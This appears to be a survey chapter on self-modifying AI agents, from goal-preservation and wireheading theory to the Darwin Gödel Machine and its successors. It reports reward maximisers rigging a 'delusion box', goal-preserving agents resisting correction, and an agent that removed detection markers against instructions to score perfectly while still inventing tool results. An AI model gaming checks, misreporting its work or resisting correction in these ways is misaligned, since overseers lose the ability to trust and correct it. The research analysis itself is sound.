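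A finite set of successful tests may also leave more than one rule possible. Suppose a learner wants to know which of two rules a teacher is using:

| Number | Last three binary digits | Is exactly one of the last two digits 1? | Is the third digit from the right 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | No | No |
| 5 | 101 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 001 | Yes | No |

The rules agree on 3, 5 and 6 and differ on 1. For this small family of rules, Lu's method can work out which questions would distinguish all the possibilities and detect when it has asked enough. The learner can rewrite the code that proposes questions, but not the record of answers or the check for completeness. For arbitrary programs, no general procedure can always supply a sufficient set of questions, even when there are only two programs and both always give an answer.

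Lu also tested whether rewriting the question-proposing code helped. After different inputs became common, a fixed list of 12 questions settled the answers for 9 per cent of inputs, averaged over the course of the questioning. A list that the system kept revising reached 50 per cent. A simple fixed method that chose questions afresh from the current sample reached 53 per cent, with less than a tenth as many of the main calculations.

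### Do working systems need such proofs?

A sceptic can point out that EURISKO and Schmidhuber's self-modifying policies improved without proving anything about their successors, and that engineers replace working programs every day based on tests. On this view, the obstacle arises only in an unusual design that nobody has to use.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistics, because both rest on assumed probabilities for the environment and for the reliability of the agent's own memory.

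Another way to avoid the problem is to leave part of the system fixed. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a discussion of the tiling research, suggests assuming a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, general enough for the rest of the system to become very powerful. The system would then never have to approve a replacement for the part that approves replacements. Lenat's protected level in EURISKO was similar.

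*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact self-verification. It argues that systems more urgently lack a functional self-model, meaning a description of how a system processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. A better self-model wouldn't remove the obstacle to exact self-verification, since the tiling agents have perfect descriptions of their own rules and still can't approve a copy. But systems often can't tell what an edit will do, as H12′ and the library's halving search illustrate, and a better self-model could help with that.

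Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proofs because small risks add up over a long series of self-modifications. If each modification has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, then 1,000 modifications have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. If each risk is one in a million, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Tests can't easily establish a risk that low, because 95 per cent confidence requires about three million trials without a failure. A proof could cover all those cases at once, provided the axioms are right.

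## Would a self-modifying agent change its own goals?

An agent might have good reason to trust its successor's reasoning and still get a bad result if the successor applies it to a different goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will tend to prevent this by protecting their goals. He described goal protection as one of several "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Other drives were to model its own operation, to improve itself, and to express its goals clearly as a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess player that is also supposed to play checkers and so needs a way to weigh one game against the other.

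Suppose the agent's utility function gives a point for each chess game it wins and nothing for checkers, and the agent expects to win 50 more games of chess. It could rewrite the function to count only checkers, at which it would win 500 games, but it would then stop playing chess. Like the Gödel machine, the agent judges a new utility function by its present one, so it values keeping the goal at 50 points and changing it at zero.

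The argument depends on the agent judging the change by its present goal and predicting how the change will affect its behaviour. Even then, an agent that keeps its goal may be able to score well more easily by changing what it observes.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modelled this with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. They asked how four agents, all variants of Hutter's AIXI, would use it.

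An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step, once it is fairly sure that the box exists. If the box is real, using it earns 1 per step, compared with an average of *r* without it. If the box isn't real, trying to use it might earn nothing, while ignoring it might earn as much as 1. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will switch to using the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. That threshold is two thirds for *r* = 0.5 and about 91 per cent for *r* = 0.9.

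An agent whose goal is to see a certain sequence of observations will have the box produce that sequence, and one that earns points for predicting its observations will have the box produce something predictable. Only the fourth agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent may not be useful, because it has no reason to do anything for people unless it learns from doing it.

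None of these agents has changed its utility function. The reward maximiser's goal was always to receive high rewards, much as EURISKO's scoring rule stayed the same while H59 falsified the records. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's proofs would not stop it from using the delusion box either.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes to remedy this by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. If the model includes the box, a false report of success doesn't count as success. Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that the agent won't rewrite this utility function into one that the box could satisfy, provided that it judges modifications by its present function and modifies itself only for a strict gain. The remedy needs an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with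 a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

### Agents that can lose their own code

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considered an agent that could change its own code and an environment that could only read that code. The paper introduced the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes this as an offer of an extremely high reward to an agent if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action.

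For example, an agent that expects to earn 600 points over the rest of its life might be offered 1,000 points to turn itself into a program that repeats one action. If the offer is false, the program will earn nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 60 per cent likely to be genuine. Losing its ability to choose matters to the agent only if it affects how many points it earns, so it can give up being an agent without changing its goal. A mistake is permanent, because the program can't reconsider.

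In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also write to the agent's code. The only remaining problem for a reward maximiser with a delusion box is then that something might replace its code and turn the box off. Ring and Orseau argue that it will behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code. Their argument covers a special case with two possible programs, the agent itself and a simpleton that sets the box to report 0, and it requires that the agent still receive true information about the world alongside the false reward. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" because they did not have rigorous proofs.

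### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and worked out when it fails. At every step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A utility function scores the history so far from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later scores, so a score *n* steps away is multiplied by γⁿ.

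Let u_t be the utility function in force at step *t*, and h_t the history up to and including that step. A *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of

u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + …

Each step is scored by the function that the agent will have by then. *Ignorant* and *realistic* agents both score everything with the present function:

u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_t(h_{t+2}) + …

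The ignorant calculation assumes that the agent will choose all later actions using its present policy, whatever it does to itself now, while the realistic calculation uses the policy that will be in force at each step.

A hypothetical parcel-sorting machine shows the difference. It will run for ten days, and its utility each day, without discounting, is the share of parcels it sorts correctly, currently 0.8. On day 1 it can leave itself unchanged, install a trivial utility function that gives every day a score of 1, or install a better sorting routine. Either change would take effect on day 2. Its self-model correctly predicts that it would stop sorting under the trivial utility function, and that the better routine would raise the share to 0.9.

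| Way of valuing the future | Leave itself alone | Install the trivial goal | Install the better routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 10 × 1 = 10.0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 0.8 + 9 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.9 |

The hedonistic machine installs the trivial goal, and the realistic one installs the better routine. The ignorant machine has no preference among the three options, because its calculation leaves out its self-model's predictions about later behaviour. A small side benefit is therefore enough to decide its choice. If installing the trivial goal requires a restart that also clears a jam, raising the first day's share to 0.9, the ignorant value of that option becomes 0.9 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.1. This is higher than the other two, so the machine installs the trivial goal, sorts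 well for a day, and then stops sorting.

Predicting its own behaviour correctly wouldn't stop the hedonistic machine from switching to the trivial function, which gives idle days a score of 1 too. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a switch is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They give the example of a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its utility to 1. They warn that such an agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score, though it might equally not care about being shut down.

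### The theorem on realistic agents

The main theorem concerns an agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic calculation. Suppose that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. Then at every later step, the policy in force, π_t, chooses an action that is as good as the one π₁ would have chosen, judged by the original utility function:

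Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here *h* is the history so far, and Q₁ is the realistic value of an action after that history. The agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that lose no value as measured by its original goal.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's present policy is optimal, and the agent is considering a successor policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every possible observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the expected value of choosing the successor. Keeping the present policy would have been better, so an optimal policy doesn't choose the flawed successor. The successor it does choose is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations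 it will never reach.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. They also prove that *every* optimal policy is safe in this way, however it breaks ties. Hibbard had shown only that there is an optimal policy that does not modify itself. The ignorant parcel machine has such a policy too, but another of its optimal policies ruins the machine.

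Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may remove the part that learns, because every later revision looks worse when judged by its first guess at what people want. It may also stop exploring if trying unfamiliar actions lowers its expected score. The theorem applies only to changes to the utility function, so the chess program could still alter the board program to report wins.

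The theorem requires an agent's first policy to be optimal. An agent that can improve its decisions by rewriting itself does not meet this requirement, so it was not rational in the theorem's sense to begin with. The theorem therefore does not apply to the parcel machine, which had a better routine to install.

### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed that requirement. They studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best available by some small amount ε in expected discounted utility. If such an agent can modify itself, the loss at a later step *t*, measured from that step on, can be as large as

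min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The first term follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, where the agent tolerates a loss of up to ε, so δ can reach ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most that any agent can earn.

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 points in discounted value. Let ε be 0.1, or 1 per cent of that:

| Steps elapsed | Largest possible expected loss from then on |
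|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 2.36 |
| 40 | 6.77 |
| 44 | 10.00 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit, with each version installing the next. With these numbers, the first 44 versions earn 1 point per step, and all later ones earn nothing. Discounted to step 1, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. Measured from step 45 or later, the agent loses all the reward it could have earned. Heavier discounting allows a faster decline. With γ = 0.5 and the same 1 per cent error, a total loss is possible after 7 steps.

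Little has gone wrong by the agent's own discounted calculation. But the result matters to designers who care about the distant future and discounted it only to make planning manageable.

Imperfect knowledge does less damage in this model than imperfect choice. If the agent always makes the choice it rates best but scores each step wrongly by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points. If its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows with time, because the agent never chooses a successor that looks worse by its nearly correct knowledge. If it also makes even small errors in choice, exponential decline becomes possible again.

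However, the example does not depend on self-modification. A fixed program instructed to work for 44 steps and then stop would also be within 0.1 of the best at step 1. Tětek and colleagues compare their self-modifying agent with fixed agents that stay within ε in every situation, but they require the self-modifying agent to be within ε only at the start. An acceptance test should therefore hold each new version to the same standard from that version's own starting point, in which case the version that installs the idle one would fail.

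These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. Their model assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody outside corrects it, and that its errors have a strict upper limit instead of a realistic distribution. They also ask whether an agent that knew about its own imprecision would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

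### Assumptions that real systems break

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. EURISKO often lacked this knowledge, as when it replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code. If the parcel machine's new routine sorted only 50% of parcels correctly instead of the predicted 90%, the machine would earn 0.8 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.3 points, which is less than it would have earned without the modification, even though its goal hadn't changed.

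Both papers also assume that a modification has no direct effect on the world. Real modifications take time and memory that the program could have used for other work.

The models treat the agent and its utility function as separate from the environment. Tětek and colleagues concede that self-modification may be impossible to define for an agent that is part of its environment, because such an agent has no clear boundary. The line between modification and learning is also unclear. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary reinforcement learning as self-modification, because they treat the whole learning procedure as one fixed policy that responds to a growing history. On that view, much of what Schmidhuber's self-modifying policies did was also the work of a single fixed policy, whose instructions included IncProb.

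Many programs do not consult a utility function before acting. EURISKO had Worth scores for its parts but no single measure of its future as a whole, so neither Omohundro's argument nor the 2025 results of Demski and colleagues on trust in successors clearly applies to it. For a program that keeps whatever passes a test, the nearest thing to a goal is the test, and whether the test survives depends on whether the program can edit it.

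## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit its own program but not the test that scores it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* as a practical attempt at Schmidhuber's design. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help, so their system tries each changed version on programming problems and counts how many it solves.

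The system is a language model inside a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its tools, prompts and working procedure. The model's weights never change, and all the self-modification happens in the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, explains why this approach became workable only recently. Earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where almost every change is useless. A language model greatly reduces the number of edits worth considering.

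Earlier systems had used language models in a similar way. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, one agent generates others and is updated according to how good their solutions are. The Gödel Agent of Xunjian Yin and colleagues, from the same year, uses a single program to solve problems and to modify itself. Zhang and colleagues object that a program that is good at solving the problems isn't always good at modifying itself.

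The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues (2025), works on programming problems, and editing its own code is one such problem. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA picks the agent with the best benchmark results so far, and that agent studies the record of past attempts, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The change is then checked separately. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python software that people have checked are solvable. The Darwin Gödel Machine works much like SICA but doesn't always build on the best agent.

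### One round of self-modification

The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The second tool handled only whole files, so changing one line meant rewriting the entire file. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple to leave room for improvement.

Each round begins with an archive of agents, which at first holds only that one. The system draws a parent at random, giving each agent a weight that depends on its benchmark score α (as a fraction) and its number *n* of children that can still edit code:

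weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has tried less often. With three invented agents in the archive, the chances are:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |

C has the best score, but B is more likely to be chosen as the parent because it has no children yet. Even A could be chosen.

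A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses a failure. It receives the parent's code, the log from a problem the parent failed to solve, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It chooses one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The parent receives this request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own. The diagnosis is meant to steer the edit, but it may not do so.

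The edited copy, called the child, first attempts 10 SWE-bench problems, mainly to show that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 problems and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, because scores on small samples are unreliable.

The system stores every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, so the benchmark score mostly affects how often an agent is chosen as a parent. The protected code includes the benchmark, the archive rules, parent selection and the diagnosis procedure.

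### From 20% to 50%

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in the staged SWE-bench subset, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the agents used o3-mini to solve problems. Their score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

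Many of the edits were ones an experienced programmer might have suggested. Agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. Later agents made several attempts at a problem and had a model pick the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

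Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most important for self-modification. In that version, agents still improved at solving problems, but the agent that edited them never changed. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. So more than half of the gain came from an unchanging editor with an archive, and at most 11 points on SWE-bench came from agents becoming better editors.

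Another figure suggests that they did become better. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the edits. The version without an archive also reached only 32.5%, even though its agents edited themselves, so self-editing alone was not enough. In that version, a bad edit became the starting point for the next one.

A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-modification or without the archive. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the Polyglot result, but the repeat runs didn't include the stripped-down versions.

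### How much was fitted to the benchmark

An agent can raise its score by becoming a better programmer or by becoming better suited to the particular problems and model. The Polyglot scores suggest some of both. The first agent scored about the same on the subset and the full benchmark, but the best one gained 24 points on the subset and only 16.5 on the full benchmark, so roughly a third of the subset gain did not carry over.

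Zhang and colleagues also moved finished agents to new settings, where they still did much better than the first agent. Memorised answers can't explain these gains. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%, without having seen any Polyglot problems. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the first agent scored 19.0%.

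The gains were much smaller in the other direction. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini, it raised the Polyglot score from 32.0% to 33.3%, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of just over one point with the Claude models suggest that most of the Polyglot edits compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

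The diagnosing model's input also included the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand and found no sign that agents had copied answers into their code. A more likely effect is that the edits will tend to suit particular problems if the diagnosis keeps drawing on them, even when each edit is a sensible general feature.

### The agent that removed the markers

Another experiment used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool request and then an invented result as ordinary text. In one case its output stated that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

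To detect this, the scaffold put special markers in its log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool result. Each agent attempted three problems and scored up to 1 point for avoiding invented results. An agent with no invented results could score up to 1 more point for using tools in every call to the model.

Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after two edits by replacing the markers in the log with a different format, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector could then no longer find any markers in the model's text, even when the model was inventing results.

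Zhang and colleagues found that this agent had not fixed the fault despite its perfect score, and the edit saved in the archive showed how it had passed. They had hidden the marker-checking code from the agents, and report that such cheating happened more often when they left the code visible.

The evidence doesn't establish that the agent planned to disable the check for its own false claims. The agent could not see the checking code, and a comment in its edit describes the change as a move to a structured format. A programmer tidying up the log might have done the same, but the instruction to leave the markers alone makes that innocent explanation less plausible. As with H59, selection would have favoured the edit whether or not anything in the system foresaw its effect.

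H59 added false entries to EURISKO's records, while this agent removed true ones. Both changed the evidence used for scoring but left the scoring code intact. Keeping the markers in protected code would have blocked this edit. For example, a program outside the agent could have recorded every use of a tool.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better programmer will also be better at modifying itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption and found weak support for it. The measures that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use to choose parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with what the parents' descendants later achieved.

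The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the share of attempted problems that its whole clade has solved. A clade is a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 problems and its two children solve 10 of 60 each, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its two children solve 33 of 60 each. A solves more problems than B, but A's clade has solved only 50 of 180, or 28%, while B's has solved 90 of 180, or 50%, so the system would usually choose B as the next parent. This measure correlated with long-term success at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks.

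The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates editing from testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a whole batch of problems, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one problem at a time to whichever agent looks promising, and creates a new agent only when it has run enough tests for the number of agents it already has.

It reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified while using 2.38 times fewer processor-hours. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor SICA exceeded 53.33% in the same comparison, although SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The test had only 60 problems, so the gap between 56.67% and 53.33% is two problems. The saving in computing time and a transfer test are both better evidence for the method than the final score. In the transfer test, an agent developed with GPT-5 mini was run with GPT-5 on a different set of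 problems, SWE-bench Lite, and matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

### Making the improver editable

Another weakness of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that its diagnosis step is fixed and written for coding. If the task were writing poetry, becoming a better poet would not help an agent edit Python. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. This is what Schmidhuber calls true recursive self-improvement, except that parent selection and scoring stay fixed in the main experiments.

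In coding, the new freedom brought no advantage. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's settings, the hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% to 30.7% for the original. The difference showed in two other fields. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. Each figure is the median of five runs on problems kept out of the search:

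| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system clearly beat the original, but its lead over the customised version was not statistically significant. So it roughly replaced the work of a person adapting the diagnosis to each field, which is useful in itself.

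The first agent's score of zero on papers is misleading because the agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The hyperagents paper acknowledges that part of the early improvement came from learning to use that format.

The next experiment was the most direct test of whether hyperagents had become better at self-modification. The experimenters took hyperagents developed on tasks involving papers and robots, prevented them from changing their meta agents, and had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the initial meta agent produced a median improvement of zero, while the transferred ones produced a substantial improvement. A further comparison indicated that nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent transferred with it. The meta agents had developed practices such as keeping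 notes between rounds and tracking performance.

This is stronger evidence than a rising benchmark score, because the ability to make improvements transferred to a field where it had not developed. But the first grading agent also scored zero because of its output format. A meta agent that had learned to fix output formats while working on research papers would have a large head start, so the test may exaggerate how general the skill is. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the hyperagents' improvement accelerates or continues without limit.

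### Comparing failures

All of these systems could make better use of their archives. An agent usually edits itself after seeing only one failure, which may not reveal what went wrong. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. An agent can look for a pattern across its own attempts at two problems, or compare its attempt at one problem with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree.

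For example, suppose one problem requires searching, editing and testing, and another requires editing, remembering and parsing. An agent that fails the first could be weak at any of its three skills. If the same weakness caused it to fail both, that weakness must be in editing. Comparing the agent with one from another branch that solved the first problem can also narrow the possibilities, because what the successful agent did differently may show what the other lacked.

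Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind make a successful repair more likely in a simplified model where each agent is a row of correct and incorrect parts. The proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. Their simulations also assume the advantage and set its size by hand, so they show how much a better diagnosis would help, but not whether a language model makes one.

In experiments, the system's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model. The resulting scaffold scored 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparisons required no extra tests because the system had already stored the attempts.

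### Evaluators that evolve

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed tests eventually stop being useful, and that no benchmark exists for some work, such as writing a research paper. Its system evolves evaluators along with the agents they judge, whereas its predecessors protected the evaluator more carefully than any other part.

An evaluator that could rewrite its own standards would soon approve everything, so the system divides its run into periods. One evaluator stays fixed during each period while challengers develop. At the end of the period, the system tests all of them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it scores better on the anchor. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because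 the old and new scores don't measure the same thing.

In coding, the evolving evaluator is a code reviewer whose opinion supplements the ordinary tests. The strongest comparison uses DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, and the model GPT-6 Astra. The rival is a hyperagent system that chooses parents by the Huxley method but has fixed evaluators. Both did their searching at low reasoning effort, and these are their scores on problems kept aside:

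| Scaffold | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Fixed evaluators | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Evolving evaluators | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

At low reasoning effort, evolving the evaluators added 7.1 points over keeping them fixed. The best evolved scaffold beat the standard one by 13.3 points at low effort, but only by 2.7 at high effort. Raising the standard scaffold's effort from low to high gained 14.2 points, slightly more than switching to the evolved scaffold at low effort. The model could evidently get much of the scaffold's benefit by reasoning for longer.

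The advantage on Polyglot was small, 71.7% against 69.9%, though the search used fewer tokens. In paper writing, the share of papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. That result is harder to interpret, because a writer might learn to please AI reviewers in general. Iacob and colleagues found that some evolved reviewers were too lenient towards machine-written work. They corrected this by saving the papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them.

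The anchor now serves the purpose that the whole benchmark used to serve. An agent can change the standards it is judged by, but only through evaluators that do well on cases it can't alter.

### Statistical tests and edits scored in advance

None of these systems requires strong evidence that a particular edit helped, but some use statistics to reduce the effect of lucky scores. The Huxley and Red Queen systems rank agents by a cautious estimate, a value that the agent's true success rate probably exceeds. If an agent has passed S tests and failed F, the Red Queen version uses the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), a standard way to represent uncertainty about the success rate given those results. The estimate is about 64% for an agent that has solved 9 of 10 problems and about 70% for one that has solved 48 of 60. The second agent ranks higher despite its lower raw score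 because it has been tested on more problems.

The Red Queen system also has a guarantee about its evaluators. If every measured score on the anchor is within η of the true score, a new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the one it replaces. If η is 3 percentage points, for example, the new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse. The guarantee doesn't cover how well an evaluator judges work unlike the anchor.

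Applying a strict test to every edit would be expensive. If a system tried 80 useless edits, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, it would have a 98% chance of accepting at least one. To keep the risk for the whole run near 5%, each useless edit could have only about a 0.06% chance of passing. Under that rule, detecting a true rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% four times out of five would take roughly 3,300 attempts by each version, if the two versions attempt separate samples of problems. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimated cost of $350 for 60 SWE-bench problems, testing one child would cost about $19,000, nearly as much as the entire original run. Giving both versions the same problems would reduce the number of attempts needed, but the test would still be too expensive to run routinely.

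One way to save money is to predict which edits are worth testing. Darzi and colleagues had their system test 96 sample edits, then fit a simple formula that predicts a child's score from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the edit. In each later round, the system proposed eight edits and tested only the one with the highest predicted score. The predictions were crude, since their rank correlations with the measured scores were between 0.18 and 0.34, and the 96 samples used up most of the testing budget.

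With GPT-4o, the method scored 87.0% on held-out problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming exercises, and the Huxley method scored 85.1% with the same number of tests. The difference over twelve paired runs was 1.92 points, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to 4.70, so the true difference could be zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods scored 86.6% and 86.5%, respectively.

The experiment is more informative about the size of the gains. It chose agents on one set of problems, scored them on another, and repeated everything twelve times. The Huxley method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's Polyglot score from 57.4% to 64.0% and GPT-4o's from 22.0% to 25.7%. These gains are real but much smaller than the famous ones. The starting scaffold already ran tests and retried once, which may explain part of the difference.

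### What the name keeps

The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles the Gödel machine in one respect. The Gödel machine can improve the program it uses to search for improvements, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the agent that solves problems also edits itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a progression from the Gödel machine in which the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof requirement with testing, and the Gödel Agent and the hyperagents then make the modification procedure editable.

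Schmidhuber's target theorem accounts for the time spent searching and the value of later rewrites, whereas a benchmark score measures one agent on one occasion and ignores the $22,000 cost of the run. The archive partly makes up for this, because a version that looks bad now can still lead to a good one, and a mistake wastes only one test. In this respect the Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to Schmidhuber's 1994 agent, which could recover from bad changes, than to the Gödel machine.

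Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, try to restore the connection with a theorem. If a system knew the true long-term value of every clade, it could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, every edit uses the same amount, tests are repeatable, and only the final agent's score counts. These assumptions remove most of the difficulties the Gödel machine was designed to handle, and a real system can only estimate a clade's value. The theorem gives a reason to look at descendants, but it doesn't give the Huxley machine the guarantee that a proof would.

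### Scores in late 2026

The scores have risen quickly, and most of the rise can't be credited to self-modification. Polyglot shows why:

| System | Language model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley method, as run by Darzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 25.7% |
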